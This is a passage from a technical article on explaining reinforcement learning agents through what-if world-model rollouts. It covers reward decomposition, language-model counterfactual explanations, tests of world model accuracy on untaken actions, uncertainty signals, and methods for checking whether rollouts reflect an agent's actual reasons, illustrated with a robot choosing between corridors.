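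- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, and the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner. Towers and colleagues change the agent's network so that it outputs these separate amounts, and the agent chooses by their sum. The explanation therefore uses the same numbers the agent uses to choose, but an existing agent must be retrained first. Averages can mislead here too. The robot's expected reward at step 2 of the short corridor is −2.5, but the actual reward on any trip is either −0.5 or −10.5.

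### Rewards by source

Reward decomposition splits an action value by where the reward comes from. In the strategy game used as an example in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), damage to enemies earns a positive reward and damage to allies a negative one. The agent receives each type separately during training and learns an action value for each, written Q_c for type c. It chooses actions by the total:

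Q(s, a) = sum of Q_c(s, a) over all types c.

According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), this kind of architecture was meant to make learning more efficient before a 2019 proposal turned it into an explanation. The explanation is a bar chart with one bar per type for each action. For the robot, the bars would have these heights:

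| Source | Long corridor | Short corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 10.0 | 8.0 | +2.0 |
| Time | −4.0 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| Slipping | 0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.2 | +1.8 |

In the long corridor, the robot loses 2.2 more reward to time, but it avoids losing 2.0 to penalties and 2.0 to missed charging. This is the clearest account so far of the robot's trade-off.

The chart doesn't show events, such as the robot missing the charger because it slips, and a bar of −2.0 could mean a one in five chance of losing 10 or a certain loss of 2. Rollouts supply this missing information, and Amitai and colleagues found that people did better with both displays than with either one alone. The designer also has to separate the types of reward before training, because a chart can't separate the reward for speed from the penalty for collisions if they arrive as one number.

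### Letting a language model ask the questions

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model runs what-if experiments and writes up the results. AXIS answers questions such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" in five steps.

1. Software converts the recorded positions, speeds and manoeuvres into text and gives it to the language model with the question.
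2. The language model requests an experiment. It can add a vehicle, remove one, make one carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a given time, or ask what one was doing at a given time.
3. The simulator goes to the right moment, makes the change and lets the vehicles drive on as usual.
4. Software converts the new states, manoeuvres and rewards into text, and the language model drafts an explanation.
5. The language model requests another experiment or stops. After at most ten rounds, it writes a final explanation from all the results.

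In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. If the simulator removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane behind vehicle 1 makes it do worse on safety, separation and efficiency. Without access to the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly attributed the lane change to vehicle 1 moving ahead and creating space.

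Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles, including lane changes, merging, unprotected turns and roundabouts. Everyone drove sensibly in five scenarios, another driver behaved irrationally in two, and some vehicles were hidden from view in three. The vehicles planned with search algorithms, so the study doesn't test explanations of a trained neural policy.

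Another language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations in place of human participants. It compared each explanation with an expert's and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. Each cell gives the result without the simulator, then with AXIS.

| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
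| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, Claude correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. AXIS therefore helped with goals for four of the five models, but its effect on next actions was mixed. Claude's ratings of how satisfying, complete, detailed and trustworthy the explanations were went down for three models.

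The improvement in correctness is probably smaller than it looks. AXIS drafts an explanation in every round, and the researchers reported the draft that Claude rated best on preference and correctness combined. The version without the simulator had no series of drafts to choose from. Picking the best of several drafts would raise the score even if the experiments didn't help. The margins of error, about 0.3 points per score, are also as large as some of the gains.

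AXIS found the main causes in the five sensible scenarios, but the language models mostly failed to account for irrational drivers and never requested an experiment that forced a vehicle to behave irrationally. When vehicles were hidden, the models either missed them or treated every other vehicle as hidden. In one of these scenarios, a car stops because another car with priority has stopped, which suggests that something is behind a building. The simulator can test this only if the language model requests the test.

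### Reasons that the rollouts do not contain

A written summary leaves out most of the trajectory and can add claims that are not in it. In the lane-change scenario, Llama's explanation was that vehicle 0 was probably avoiding a conflict or making space, while o4-mini's was that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid braking, which matches the researchers' description. Removing vehicle 1 shows that vehicle 1 caused the lane change, but the result is consistent with either motive. The motive matters for prediction because a driver who only wants to avoid a collision may be content to follow a slow car at a safe distance.

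Language models can also fill gaps with what they already know. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) asked three models to explain why agents had failed at simple games, including LunarLander. They then removed the game's name and reversed the order of the numbers describing each state. With GPT-5 as the judge, the explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored higher for concision and helpfulness but lower for correctness, while DeepSeek-R1's improved on every measure. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had been relying on memorized knowledge of the game. The changes also made the records harder to read, which could explain some of the drop in correctness.

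Almost any language model given rollouts in which the robot slips would write that the robot takes the long corridor to avoid falling, even if the short corridor was locked during training. The rollouts show the robot falling but not why it chose the long corridor, so the language model supplies that reason itself.

One safeguard is to require a logged rollout for every statement and print that evidence next to it. Logged rollouts can support "The robot slipped in 21 of 100 imagined trips down the short corridor," but "It takes the long corridor because it might slip" needs another experiment, such as drying the floor and seeing whether the robot switches to the short one.

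## Check that the model is right about actions the agent did not take

A trained robot takes the long corridor almost every day, so its records contain little about the short one. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 recorded trips went down the short corridor, all early in training, and the robot slipped on one of them. A world model fitted to these records puts the chance of slipping there at about 5%, although the true chance is 20%. An underestimate this large is plausible, since 20 trips would produce at most one slip about 7% of the time.

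According to this model, the short corridor is worth 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × (−11) = 7.05, which is more than the long corridor's 6.0. An engineer who asks why the robot takes the long corridor gets rollouts in which the short one is better. The explanation contradicts the robot's choice, and a viewer will probably blame the robot.

An ordinary accuracy test won't catch this error. The model's estimate of the risk is off by 0.15, but only on 2% of trips, so its average error is 0.003 if it is right about the long corridor. What-if rollouts are least reliable where people need them, because the model learned mostly from what the agent did, which rarely includes the foil. Further training can make this worse, since a better policy tries the foil less often.

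The errors left in the model also depend on how the agent chooses its actions. If the robot planned with this model, which underestimates the risk of slipping, it would take the short corridor, start slipping and collect the data that corrects the estimate. If the model instead overestimated the risk at 50%, the robot would avoid the corridor and never collect that data. So a planning agent's remaining errors will tend to make the foil look too bad, which makes the agent's choices look better than they are. A policy that doesn't use the model can leave errors in either direction.

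### Where the errors collect

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a version of Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated control tasks and examined where its rollouts went wrong. The errors clustered in rarely visited states, especially at the edges of what the data covered. The model sometimes gave an unfamiliar maze the walls of one from its training data, or generated impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. It could also produce a plausible future that hardly depended on the action. That failure is the worst for a what-if comparison, because the fact and the foil will look alike and the viewer will conclude that the choice didn't matter.

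A simple test of whether the model ignores actions is to shuffle the actions among recorded examples and measure how much the prediction error rises. Hansen and Wang count the actions as ignored if the error with shuffled actions is less than 1.1 times the normal error. On ten tasks the model had never seen, the ratio was 1.12. Fine-tuning on 50 trajectories per task raised the ratio to 2.00 when the trajectories came from random actions and to 2.42 when they came from people playing.

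They conclude that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage, not architecture. Their experiments support the claim about data better than the claim about architecture, since they varied the data much more than the model.

### Score the effect of the action

Shuffling shows only that the model reacts to the action. A model that sent the robot left whenever it should go right would pass easily. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose an action-perturbation score that measures whether the reaction is correct:

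score = ‖predicted effect − true effect‖ / ‖true effect‖

The effect is the difference between two outcomes from the same starting state, one after the original action and one after a changed action. A model scores 0 if it predicts the effect exactly, and 1 if it ignores the action and so predicts no effect. A score above 1 is worse than ignoring the action. Constant errors cancel in the difference, so a model that places every object 3 cm too far to the left can still score 0.

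Gaggar and colleagues apply the formula to positions, but it also works for the robot's totals. Switching from the long corridor to the short one changes the average total by 4.2 − 6.0 = −1.8. The model with the 5% slip predicts a change of 7.05 − 6.0 = +1.05, so its score is |1.05 + 1.8| / 1.8 = 1.58. This is a larger error than predicting no difference between the corridors, which would score 1.

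For their experiment, they took TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model, and retrained only the part that predicts the next state. Each version learned from 100,000 steps of a different kind of data. They then changed single actions in 50 of the agent's runs and compared the predicted effects with the simulated ones. The scores five steps later were:

| Training data | Pushing a cube | Inserting a peg |
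|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| Expert demonstrations with noise added to the actions | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| A uniform sweep of the workspace | 2.28 | 1.53 |
| Lowest score that the measurement allows | 0.37 | 0.19 |

With the peg, the model trained on plain demonstrations did worse than ignoring the action. A test of predicted positions could have missed this problem. One step ahead, the model had the same position error (0.025) as the one trained on noisy demonstrations, but it scored 0.89 on the effects of actions, while the other scored 0.65.

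The uniform sweep covered the workspace most evenly but did worst in both columns, probably because it left too little data near the task. It therefore matters which parts of the workspace the data covers. Training with noise doesn't fully solve the problem either, since ten steps ahead that model scored 1.31 on the cube and 1.43 on the peg.

The score requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. It also replays the later actions unchanged, unlike a what-if rollout.

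Language models that serve as world models, as in WebDreamer, can fail a similar test. Li, Yu and colleagues (*CIVWORLDBENCH*, 2026) continued saved games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, with and without an edit, such as a change to a civilization's treasury. Eleven language models forecast the effect of each edit. Nine scored below −0.3 in the main setting, on a scale where predicting no effect scores 0 and an exact forecast scores 1. Chance events in the game limit even an ideal forecaster to about 0.39, but they can't explain a negative score.

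Most of the models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but its size badly. They also changed their forecasts as much for placebo edits, which had little or no relevant impact, as for real ones. Mentioning a change in the prompt seems to be enough to produce a large predicted effect. Anyone who uses a language model to predict what another click would have done should also test a placebo edit.

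### The Intervention Gap audit

A high action-perturbation score doesn't show what went wrong. The model may no longer accurately represent the quantity that matters, or it may represent the quantity accurately but predict the wrong change. Vakalis separates these possibilities with an audit. Before looking at any model, the designer has to choose a quantity, a number of steps, a set of starting situations and a set of actions. The audit has three checks.

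1. **Is the quantity readable from the model's state?** Encode real observations and fit a simple linear readout that recovers the quantity from the encoding. Test the readout on new situations.
2. **Is the action's real effect detectable?** Carry out different actions in the environment from the same starting state and encode the real outcomes. See whether the readout picks up the difference between them.
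3. **Does the imagined effect match the real one?** Run the same actions through the model and apply the same readout to the imagined outcomes. Compare the result with the real effect, with a prediction of no effect, and with the readout's error on the real outcomes.

A model that fails either of the first two checks counts as untested, not as passing. This happened to three TD-MPC2 models in one of Vakalis's tests.

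The most striking failure came from three copies of LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from video without rewards. The task was Cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal runs, and the quantity checked was the speed of its torso after five steps. All three passed the first two checks, but the second was lenient, since even on real outcomes the readout explained only 13–20% of the variation in the actions' effects. On the imagined outcomes, R² was between −6.33 and −3.36, where 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than predicting no effect.

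Most of what the models imagined was nevertheless about right. The overall change in the encoded state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine similarity of 0.85–0.89 (1 means the same direction). But the part that encoded torso speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A general measure of similarity between imagined and real futures would have missed this error.

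Other models failed less badly. Five copies of PreJEPA, which predicts the features of a fixed image encoder, mostly shrank the effects towards zero on Cheetah. They scored between −0.005 and 0.064, compared with about 0.39 for the readout on real outcomes. On Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins a hinged body, three copies of LeWorldModel scored −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367, against 0.733–0.789 on real outcomes. These copies differed only in their random starting points, so a passing score for one trained model is poor evidence that another copy would pass.

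Vakalis also compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, using a coarser measure of each model's error in predicting the outcomes of actions. The agents' returns tended to fall as this error rose, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The error in predicted rewards stayed between 0.03 and 0.09 for all five models. The largest model was nearly the best at predicting rewards, but it had the worst action-outcome error and performed very poorly. These results show that accurate reward predictions don't guarantee accurate what-if rollouts, though five models from one training recipe can't establish a general rule.

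The coarser measure can also mislead, because it scores where the model's prediction ends up rather than the difference between the effects of two actions. LeWorldModel's error on this measure was less than half of TD-MPC2's, yet LeWorldModel failed the matched comparison worst of all. The matched comparison is the better test for what-if explanations because they depend on the difference between two actions.

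Vakalis ran only the first check on DreamerV3, which several explanation methods build on. The quantity could be read from the model's full set of probabilities for the image code, but not from a single sampled code or from the memory, and a rollout carries forward only those two. Vakalis did not test whether DreamerV3's imagined effects are right.

A small driving study of the same type of world model suggests that imagined states may lose information about obstacles. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam trained a classifier to detect obstacles from the model's state. It scored 0.85 on states based on real observations and 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They trained only one model, but this kind of loss could make explanations misleading. If an agent avoids a route because of an obstacle, a rollout that has lost the obstacle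 will show the route as safe.

### Common, rare and unfamiliar alternatives

The drop in a model's accuracy should depend on how unusual the foil is. Bae and Kim (2026), in *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested this for models that predict what will occupy the space around a car. For each of 150 recorded scenes, they generated nine alternative trajectories by changing the car's speed, its steering or both. They measured each one's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training data and compared it with the same distances for the training trajectories. Common trajectories fell at or below the 90th percentile, rare ones roughly between the 95th and the 99th, and out-of-distribution ones beyond the 99th.

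The table gives the average overlap between predicted and correct contents of the space, in percent.

| Model | Common | Rare | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 23.2 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| COME | 31.8 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| I²-World | 34.8 | 32.2 | 23.1 |
| ReCast (Bae and Kim's model) | 37.8 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| Rigid shift of the last observed scene | 36.2 | 35.6 | 35.9 |

I²-World had the best score on the trajectories that the cars actually drove, so anyone choosing by the usual benchmark would have picked the wrong model for what-if questions. Every learned model became less accurate when given another trajectory's actions. They all responded to the action to some extent, but less reliably as the action became more unusual.

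The rigid shift in the last row beat all the learned models on rare and out-of-distribution trajectories, even though it predicts no movement by anyone else and just redraws the last scene from the car's new position. The test favours it because Bae and Kim made the correct answers by redrawing the recorded future in the same way. For the same reason, the other road users never react to the car's new actions. If the foil is to brake hard, a good score on this test doesn't show that the model can predict whether the car behind will stop.

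ReCast's results also suggest that poor training-data coverage is not the only problem. ReCast calculates how the car's movement shifts the scene instead of learning this from examples. Adding this calculation to an otherwise similar model trained on the same data raised the out-of-distribution score from 9.2 to 30.2.

### What uncertainty can warn of

Often nobody can carry out the foil to check the model's prediction, so it would help to know when that prediction is unreliable. The usual signal is disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained copies of the model, which tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is thin. Ni and colleagues used this disagreement to decide when to end a rollout.

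But five copies fitted to the same 20 trips may all put the chance of slipping near 5%, even if those trips were misleading. Disagreement among the copies can only show that the data didn't settle a prediction.

Disagreement is also less reliable for unfamiliar actions. Vakalis found that disagreement among the five PreJEPA copies had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error when the actions were typical of the agent's policy. With random actions, the correlation fell to 0.027, so disagreement gave almost no indication of which predictions were wrong. Over a wide range of situations and actions, other models did better, with correlations of 0.776 for TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for LeWorldModel. An obvious remedy, adding a penalty for distance from the training data, made both slightly worse.

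In Dreamer-type models, the warning can fade partway through a rollout. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran 50-step rollouts on four simulated movement tasks and replayed the same actions in the simulator. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing.

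Berger and colleagues think the imagined states drift towards familiar ones, where the copies agree. They base this on plots of the rollouts and present it as an observation, not a definitive finding. The models also predicted too much reward, possibly because the trained agent did well in the familiar states.

A rollout of the short corridor could start in unfamiliar states and, after a few steps, continue as if the robot were rolling along the long corridor, with every copy of the model agreeing that it doesn't slip. Disagreement just after the foil is therefore more informative than the average over the whole video, and low disagreement later doesn't show that the rollout is accurate.

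Hansen and Wang offer two signals that take less compute because they need only one model. The first measures how much a predicted state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second measures how much predictions vary between random seeds. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with rollout quality had an absolute value of about 0.80. These sequences came from training tasks, so they are an easier test than a foil that nobody has tried. More encouragingly, on the ten unseen tasks, the re-encoding signal fell from 3.9 to 1.0 after fine-tuning on human play.

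Variation between seeds has to be interpreted carefully when outcomes depend on chance. Rollouts of the short corridor should differ, because the robot slips on one trip in five. A model that always predicted a safe arrival would produce less varied rollouts, but it would be wrong.

### Find the part that failed

The total predicted for the foil can be wrong because the imagined future, the predicted rewards or the value assigned to the last state is wrong. In *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation*, Wenninghoff and Schwammberger (2025) distinguish these errors for agents that learn in imagination, such as Dreamer, by comparing the imagined states, actions, values and rewards with the observed trajectory at each step. Where the two diverge indicates whether the world model, the reward prediction or the value estimate failed.

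Suppose an engineer sends the robot down the short corridor 100 times and it slips 20 times. Any of the following errors would make the short corridor look better than the long one.

- **World model:** The imagined robot slips only 5 times in 100, so the corridor seems to be worth 7.05.
- **Reward prediction:** The imagined robot slips 20 times, but the predicted reward for a slip is 0 instead of −10. The corridor seems to be worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.2.
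- **Value estimate:** The slips and rewards are right, but the rollout stops after two steps and the critic values a safe robot at 12 instead of 9. The corridor seems to be worth 0.8 × (12 − 1) + 0.2 × (−11) = 6.6.

Each error needs a different repair, and more trips down the corridor would be a slow way to fix a critic. The comparison requires an observed trajectory, which always exists for the fact but exists for the foil only if someone carries it out. When outcomes depend on chance, one mismatch also proves little, because even a perfect model would fairly often imagine a safe trip when the real one ends in a slip.

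### Give the model data about the foil

World models can learn the effects of actions more directly than by copying recordings. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) presents a training method called AFFECT. A robot acts while software adds random noise to its actions and records the noise. Let g be some feature of the noise, adjusted so that its average is zero, and let φ be some feature of the video that follows. Training pushes the model towards

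average of g × φ(generated video) = average of g × φ(recorded video).

If harder pushes move a cube farther in the recordings, they must do so in the generated videos too. If the generated cube moved left whenever the real one moved right, the average positions could still match, but the product of push and displacement would have the wrong sign. The method works on real robots because it never requires resetting them to the same starting state.

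The main test compared how often various policies succeeded inside the world model and on the real robot. AFFECT raised the correlation between the two success rates from 0.47 to 0.79 on one robot arm, and from 0.30 to 0.69 on a two-armed robot with a different world model. It also improved planning in simulated pick-and-place tasks, where the success rate was 60.0% with the original model and 68.3% with the AFFECT version. Picking at random among the same candidate actions succeeded 46.7% of the time. These are good results, but a model can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about a particular decision.

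The model mainly learns from noise about small departures from what the agent already does. Noise can show what happens if a gripper closes slightly too far to the left, but it won't take the robot in the long corridor through the other door. Someone has to collect that data deliberately. Hansen and Wang do this by imagining several trajectories and carrying out the one with the strongest warning signal. With 50 trajectories per unseen task, this raised the planning score from 0.276 to 0.325, while data from experts or human players raised it to 0.362.

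A simple experiment is enough in the robot's case. After 100 trips down the short corridor, the estimated chance of slipping would be between 0.12 and 0.28 more than 95% of the time. That whole range is above 0.105, the point at which the long corridor becomes the better choice. The robot would fall about 20 times during the experiment, which is a good reason to use a simulator if there is one.

### Before showing anyone a rollout

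1. Count how often the training data contains the foil in similar situations, and print the number beside the rollout. "Based on 20 trips" is a useful warning in itself.
2. Swap the fact and the foil for other actions. If the imagined futures barely change, don't use the model for what-if questions.
3. Try a placebo, such as a different colour of wallpaper. If the predicted total moves as much as it does for the foil, the comparison is worthless.
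4. If a simulator or a safe test site is available, carry out both actions from the same state, many times if chance matters. Run the three checks of the audit on the quantity that the explanation mentions.
5. Score the difference between the two actions. If the score is 1 or more, withhold the comparison.
6. Look at disagreement in the first few steps after the foil. If it is high, label the rollout as a guess. If it is low, the other checks are still necessary.
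7. If the foil looks better than the agent's choice, find out which part of the prediction is responsible before calling the choice a mistake.
8. Repeat the checks whenever someone retrains the model.

The fifth step doesn't apply to rollouts that a planning agent logged before it acted. These are worth showing even when wrong, with a caption that gives the real outcome.

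## Test whether the trajectory reflects the agent's reasons

Suppose an engineer has a perfectly accurate simulator. In 100 simulated trips down the short corridor, the robot slips 20 times. Three robots take the long corridor, and the engineer can show the same accurate video for each of them.

- The wet-floor robot has learned that it might slip, and values the short corridor at 4.2.
- The detour robot learned its values while builders had diverted the short corridor, which then had a dry floor and took 14 steps. It values that corridor at 10 − 14 × 0.5 = 3.0.
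- The habit robot trained where the short corridor was locked, and it goes the long way whatever the floor is like.

The video is accurate about the corridor in all three cases, but it gives the reason only for the wet-floor robot. Changing the building would reveal the difference, if the robots can see the changes. If the floor dries, only the wet-floor robot switches. If instead the long corridor grows to 15 steps, it is worth 2.5, so the detour robot switches too, but the habit robot doesn't switch in either case.

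An inaccurate rollout can still be faithful to the agent's reasons, like those of the planning robot whose world model exaggerated the chance of slipping. Correcting such rollouts before showing them to anyone makes them more accurate but less faithful.

### What researchers measure

Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about language models, holds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *xSRL* (2024) measures how closely the values in an explanation match the agent's own. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls.

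*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. The written reasoning must be a causal link between what the model observes and what it does. Checking this requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes.

These measures can give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that no two of three criteria always rank explanations in the same order. So it is better to report which test an explanation passed than to call it faithful.

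Four tests are useful for what-if rollouts. The first two compare the rollout with the agent's behaviour and values. The last two intervene on the agent, so they provide stronger evidence about causes.

| Test | Agent that scores rollouts before acting | Agent trained in imagination | Model-free agent with an outside simulator | Agent that may plan internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rollout predict choices in new states? | Pass: the agent tends to follow such plans. Fail: it replans, or chose for another reason. | Pass: the world model forecasts the policy. Fail: the model or the stated reason is wrong. | Pass: the simulator forecasts the policy. Fail: the simulator or the stated reason is wrong. | Pass: the activations contain information about later moves. Fail: there is no plan, or the readout missed it. |
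| Do its returns rank actions as the agent does? | Pass: expected, since the scores drive the choice. Fail: the agent used other rollouts, or something else decided. | Pass: the policy may have learned from such futures. Fail: the model has changed, or the policy learned something else. | Pass: the agent's values have the right order. Fail: the agent or the simulator is wrong. | Pass: the plan and the returns favour the same action. Fail: the plan may not track reward. |
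| Does changing the imagined future change the action? | Pass: that prediction affected the choice. Fail: it didn't, or the edit was too weak. | Always fails when the agent acts. Retraining on edited futures can show whether they shape the policy. | Always fails, because the agent never receives the rollout. | Pass: the activations work as a plan. Fail: they only accompany it, or the edit was too weak. |
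| Does removing the planning step change the action? | Pass: the choice needed planning. Fail: the policy alone would have made it. | There is no planning step to remove. | There is no planning step to remove. | Pass: the removed activations matter. Fail: others can replace them. |

### Predicting what the agent will do

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network got all five moves right 40% of the time when given a MuZero agent's current state and action, and 87% of the time when also given the rollout that MuZero's search had visited most. MuZero searches again before every move, so it could have departed from these plans, but it evidently tends to follow them.

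The same researchers also tested post-hoc rollouts on two agents that choose their moves without a world model. One of them, IMPALA, shows no sign of planning. Rollouts from a separately trained world model predicted these agents' behavior even better than MuZero's plans predicted its own. IMPALA presumably had no plan, and the rollouts predicted it well because they ran its real policy in a nearly perfect copy of the game. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that an agent considered future outcomes when choosing its moves.

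Cases in which the world model is wrong are more informative. Chung and colleagues degraded the world models by shrinking them, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves, or blurring its position. This generally harmed action predictions less when they came from a planning agent's own plans than from simulating another agent. An agent can carry out a plan based on a false prediction, whereas a policy simulated in a bad model reaches unfamiliar states and behaves strangely. If the agent acts as though an error in a rollout were true, that is good evidence that it used the rollout.

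An explanation should also predict what happens when its stated reason is removed. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* on three Crafter policies they had trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. For each written explanation, a language model proposed five edits to the game state and gave the action that the explanation implied after each edit. The researchers then ran the real policy on the edited states.

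Explanations from a language model without tools scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness over 41 questions. FAX, the method proposed in the same study, splits a draft into claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the policy, and removes those that fail. This raised faithfulness to 0.46. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft instead gave only 0.18, so the improvement came from testing the claims. FAX has some advantage because it checks its drafts with the same kind of edit that the evaluation uses. The tests may also be easier for explanations that make simple claims.

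The same check works for the counterfactual states that Singh and colleagues generate. They describe these images as showing what the agent was expecting, which is too strong for DreamerV3 because its actor doesn't use predictions to choose actions. But the images also imply that the agent would take the foil in the state shown, and anyone can test this by putting the agent in that state.

### Ranking the actions

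Comparing returns with the agent's values can easily miss a false belief. If waiting is allowed, the detour robot values the long corridor at 6.0, waiting at 5.5 and the short corridor at 3.0. The accurate simulator gives returns of 6.0, 5.5 and 4.2. The order is the same, so the wet-floor video passes if only the order is compared. Comparing the amounts, as *xSRL* does, would reveal the difference of 1.2 for the short corridor. Even equal amounts wouldn't show that the video reflects the robot's reasons, because two robots can learn identical values from different routes.

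A failed test is more useful than a passed one because it can rule out a reason. With the world model trained on only 20 trips, the imagined return was 7.05 for the short corridor, higher than for the long one, but the robot took the long corridor. It therefore didn't choose by comparing those returns. For a fair test, the rollouts should run to the end of the task. If they stop early and add the agent's own value estimate, some of the agreement with the agent's choice comes from that estimate.

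### What MuZero's model represents

For an agent that plans, the ranking largely comes from the rollouts, so their contents matter. As *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes, MuZero's training adjusts its model's hidden states so that the rewards and values read from them match their targets. The hidden states also have to predict the policy, but they don't have to predict the next image or represent anything else. MuZero could therefore represent a heavy penalty at step 2 without representing water, a floor or a fall.

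*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained versions of MuZero to turn their hidden states back into observations in two board games and three Atari games. The model became less accurate over longer simulations, and its hidden states were better in the board games than in the Atari games. The agents still played well because planning corrected some of the errors. But the added training rewards a model for keeping visual detail that ordinary MuZero can discard, so a clear picture from one of these versions doesn't show that an ordinary MuZero agent imagines the same thing.

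The predictions are least reliable for actions the agent would seldom take. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero agents trained on the cart and pole, LunarLander and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the predicted total reward with the true one for every possible sequence of four or eight actions from many states. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. Even for the agent's usual behaviour, errors grew with the horizon.

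He and colleagues then made the search treat all moves as equally promising at first, instead of letting the learned policy guide it, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in LunarLander and Breakout. On the cart and pole, it did much worse than the same search with the true model. They conclude that the learned policy keeps the search close to actions whose outcomes the model predicts well.

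This guidance can also be the real reason for a choice. MuZero simulates the move with the highest score, which is

score = average return + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n).

P is the probability that the learned policy gives the move, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of simulations so far. The factor 1.25 grows slightly with N. Suppose the policy gives the short corridor a probability of 0.01, and the first 49 simulations all went down the long one. With returns scaled from 0 to 1 and untried moves starting at 0, the short corridor scores 1.25 × 0.01 × 7 = 0.09. The long corridor scores 1.25 × 0.99 × 7 / 50 = 0.17 plus its return, so the fiftieth simulation goes there too.

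The log then contains no trip down the short corridor. The robot planned, but it rejected the short corridor out of habit. An engineer could use the model to simulate the trip afterwards, but that rollout would not have influenced the choice and would come from the region where the model is least accurate.

### Finding and changing a plan inside a network

Some model-free agents get better at Sokoban when they have more time to compute before moving, which suggests that they plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for the plan in an agent called DRC (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Its network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move.

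The researchers hypothesized that the network stores two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can be "never". They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these facts from a square's 32 numbers. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so they weren't just computing the solution from the board. When plotted on the board, the predictions formed connected routes, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps.

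To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At each step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a vector at the start of the long route, pointing along it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent, with those for random vectors of similar size in parentheses.

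| Edited route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 94.6 (33.7) | 90.1 (29.8) | 98.8 (27.8) |
| Box's | 56.2 (31.5) | 72.7 (30.9) | 80.6 (4.1) |

In the examples shown, the decoded plan also changed to the longer route, so the edits seem to have changed more than the next move. The comparison with random vectors is rather noisy, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. Still, the experiment is much better evidence of an imagined future than any prediction score, because the researchers read the plan, changed it and got the behaviour that the changed plan implied.

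Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler representation in another DRC network. Many of the 32 numbers per square in each layer directly encode a direction in which the agent or a box will move. Erasing what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

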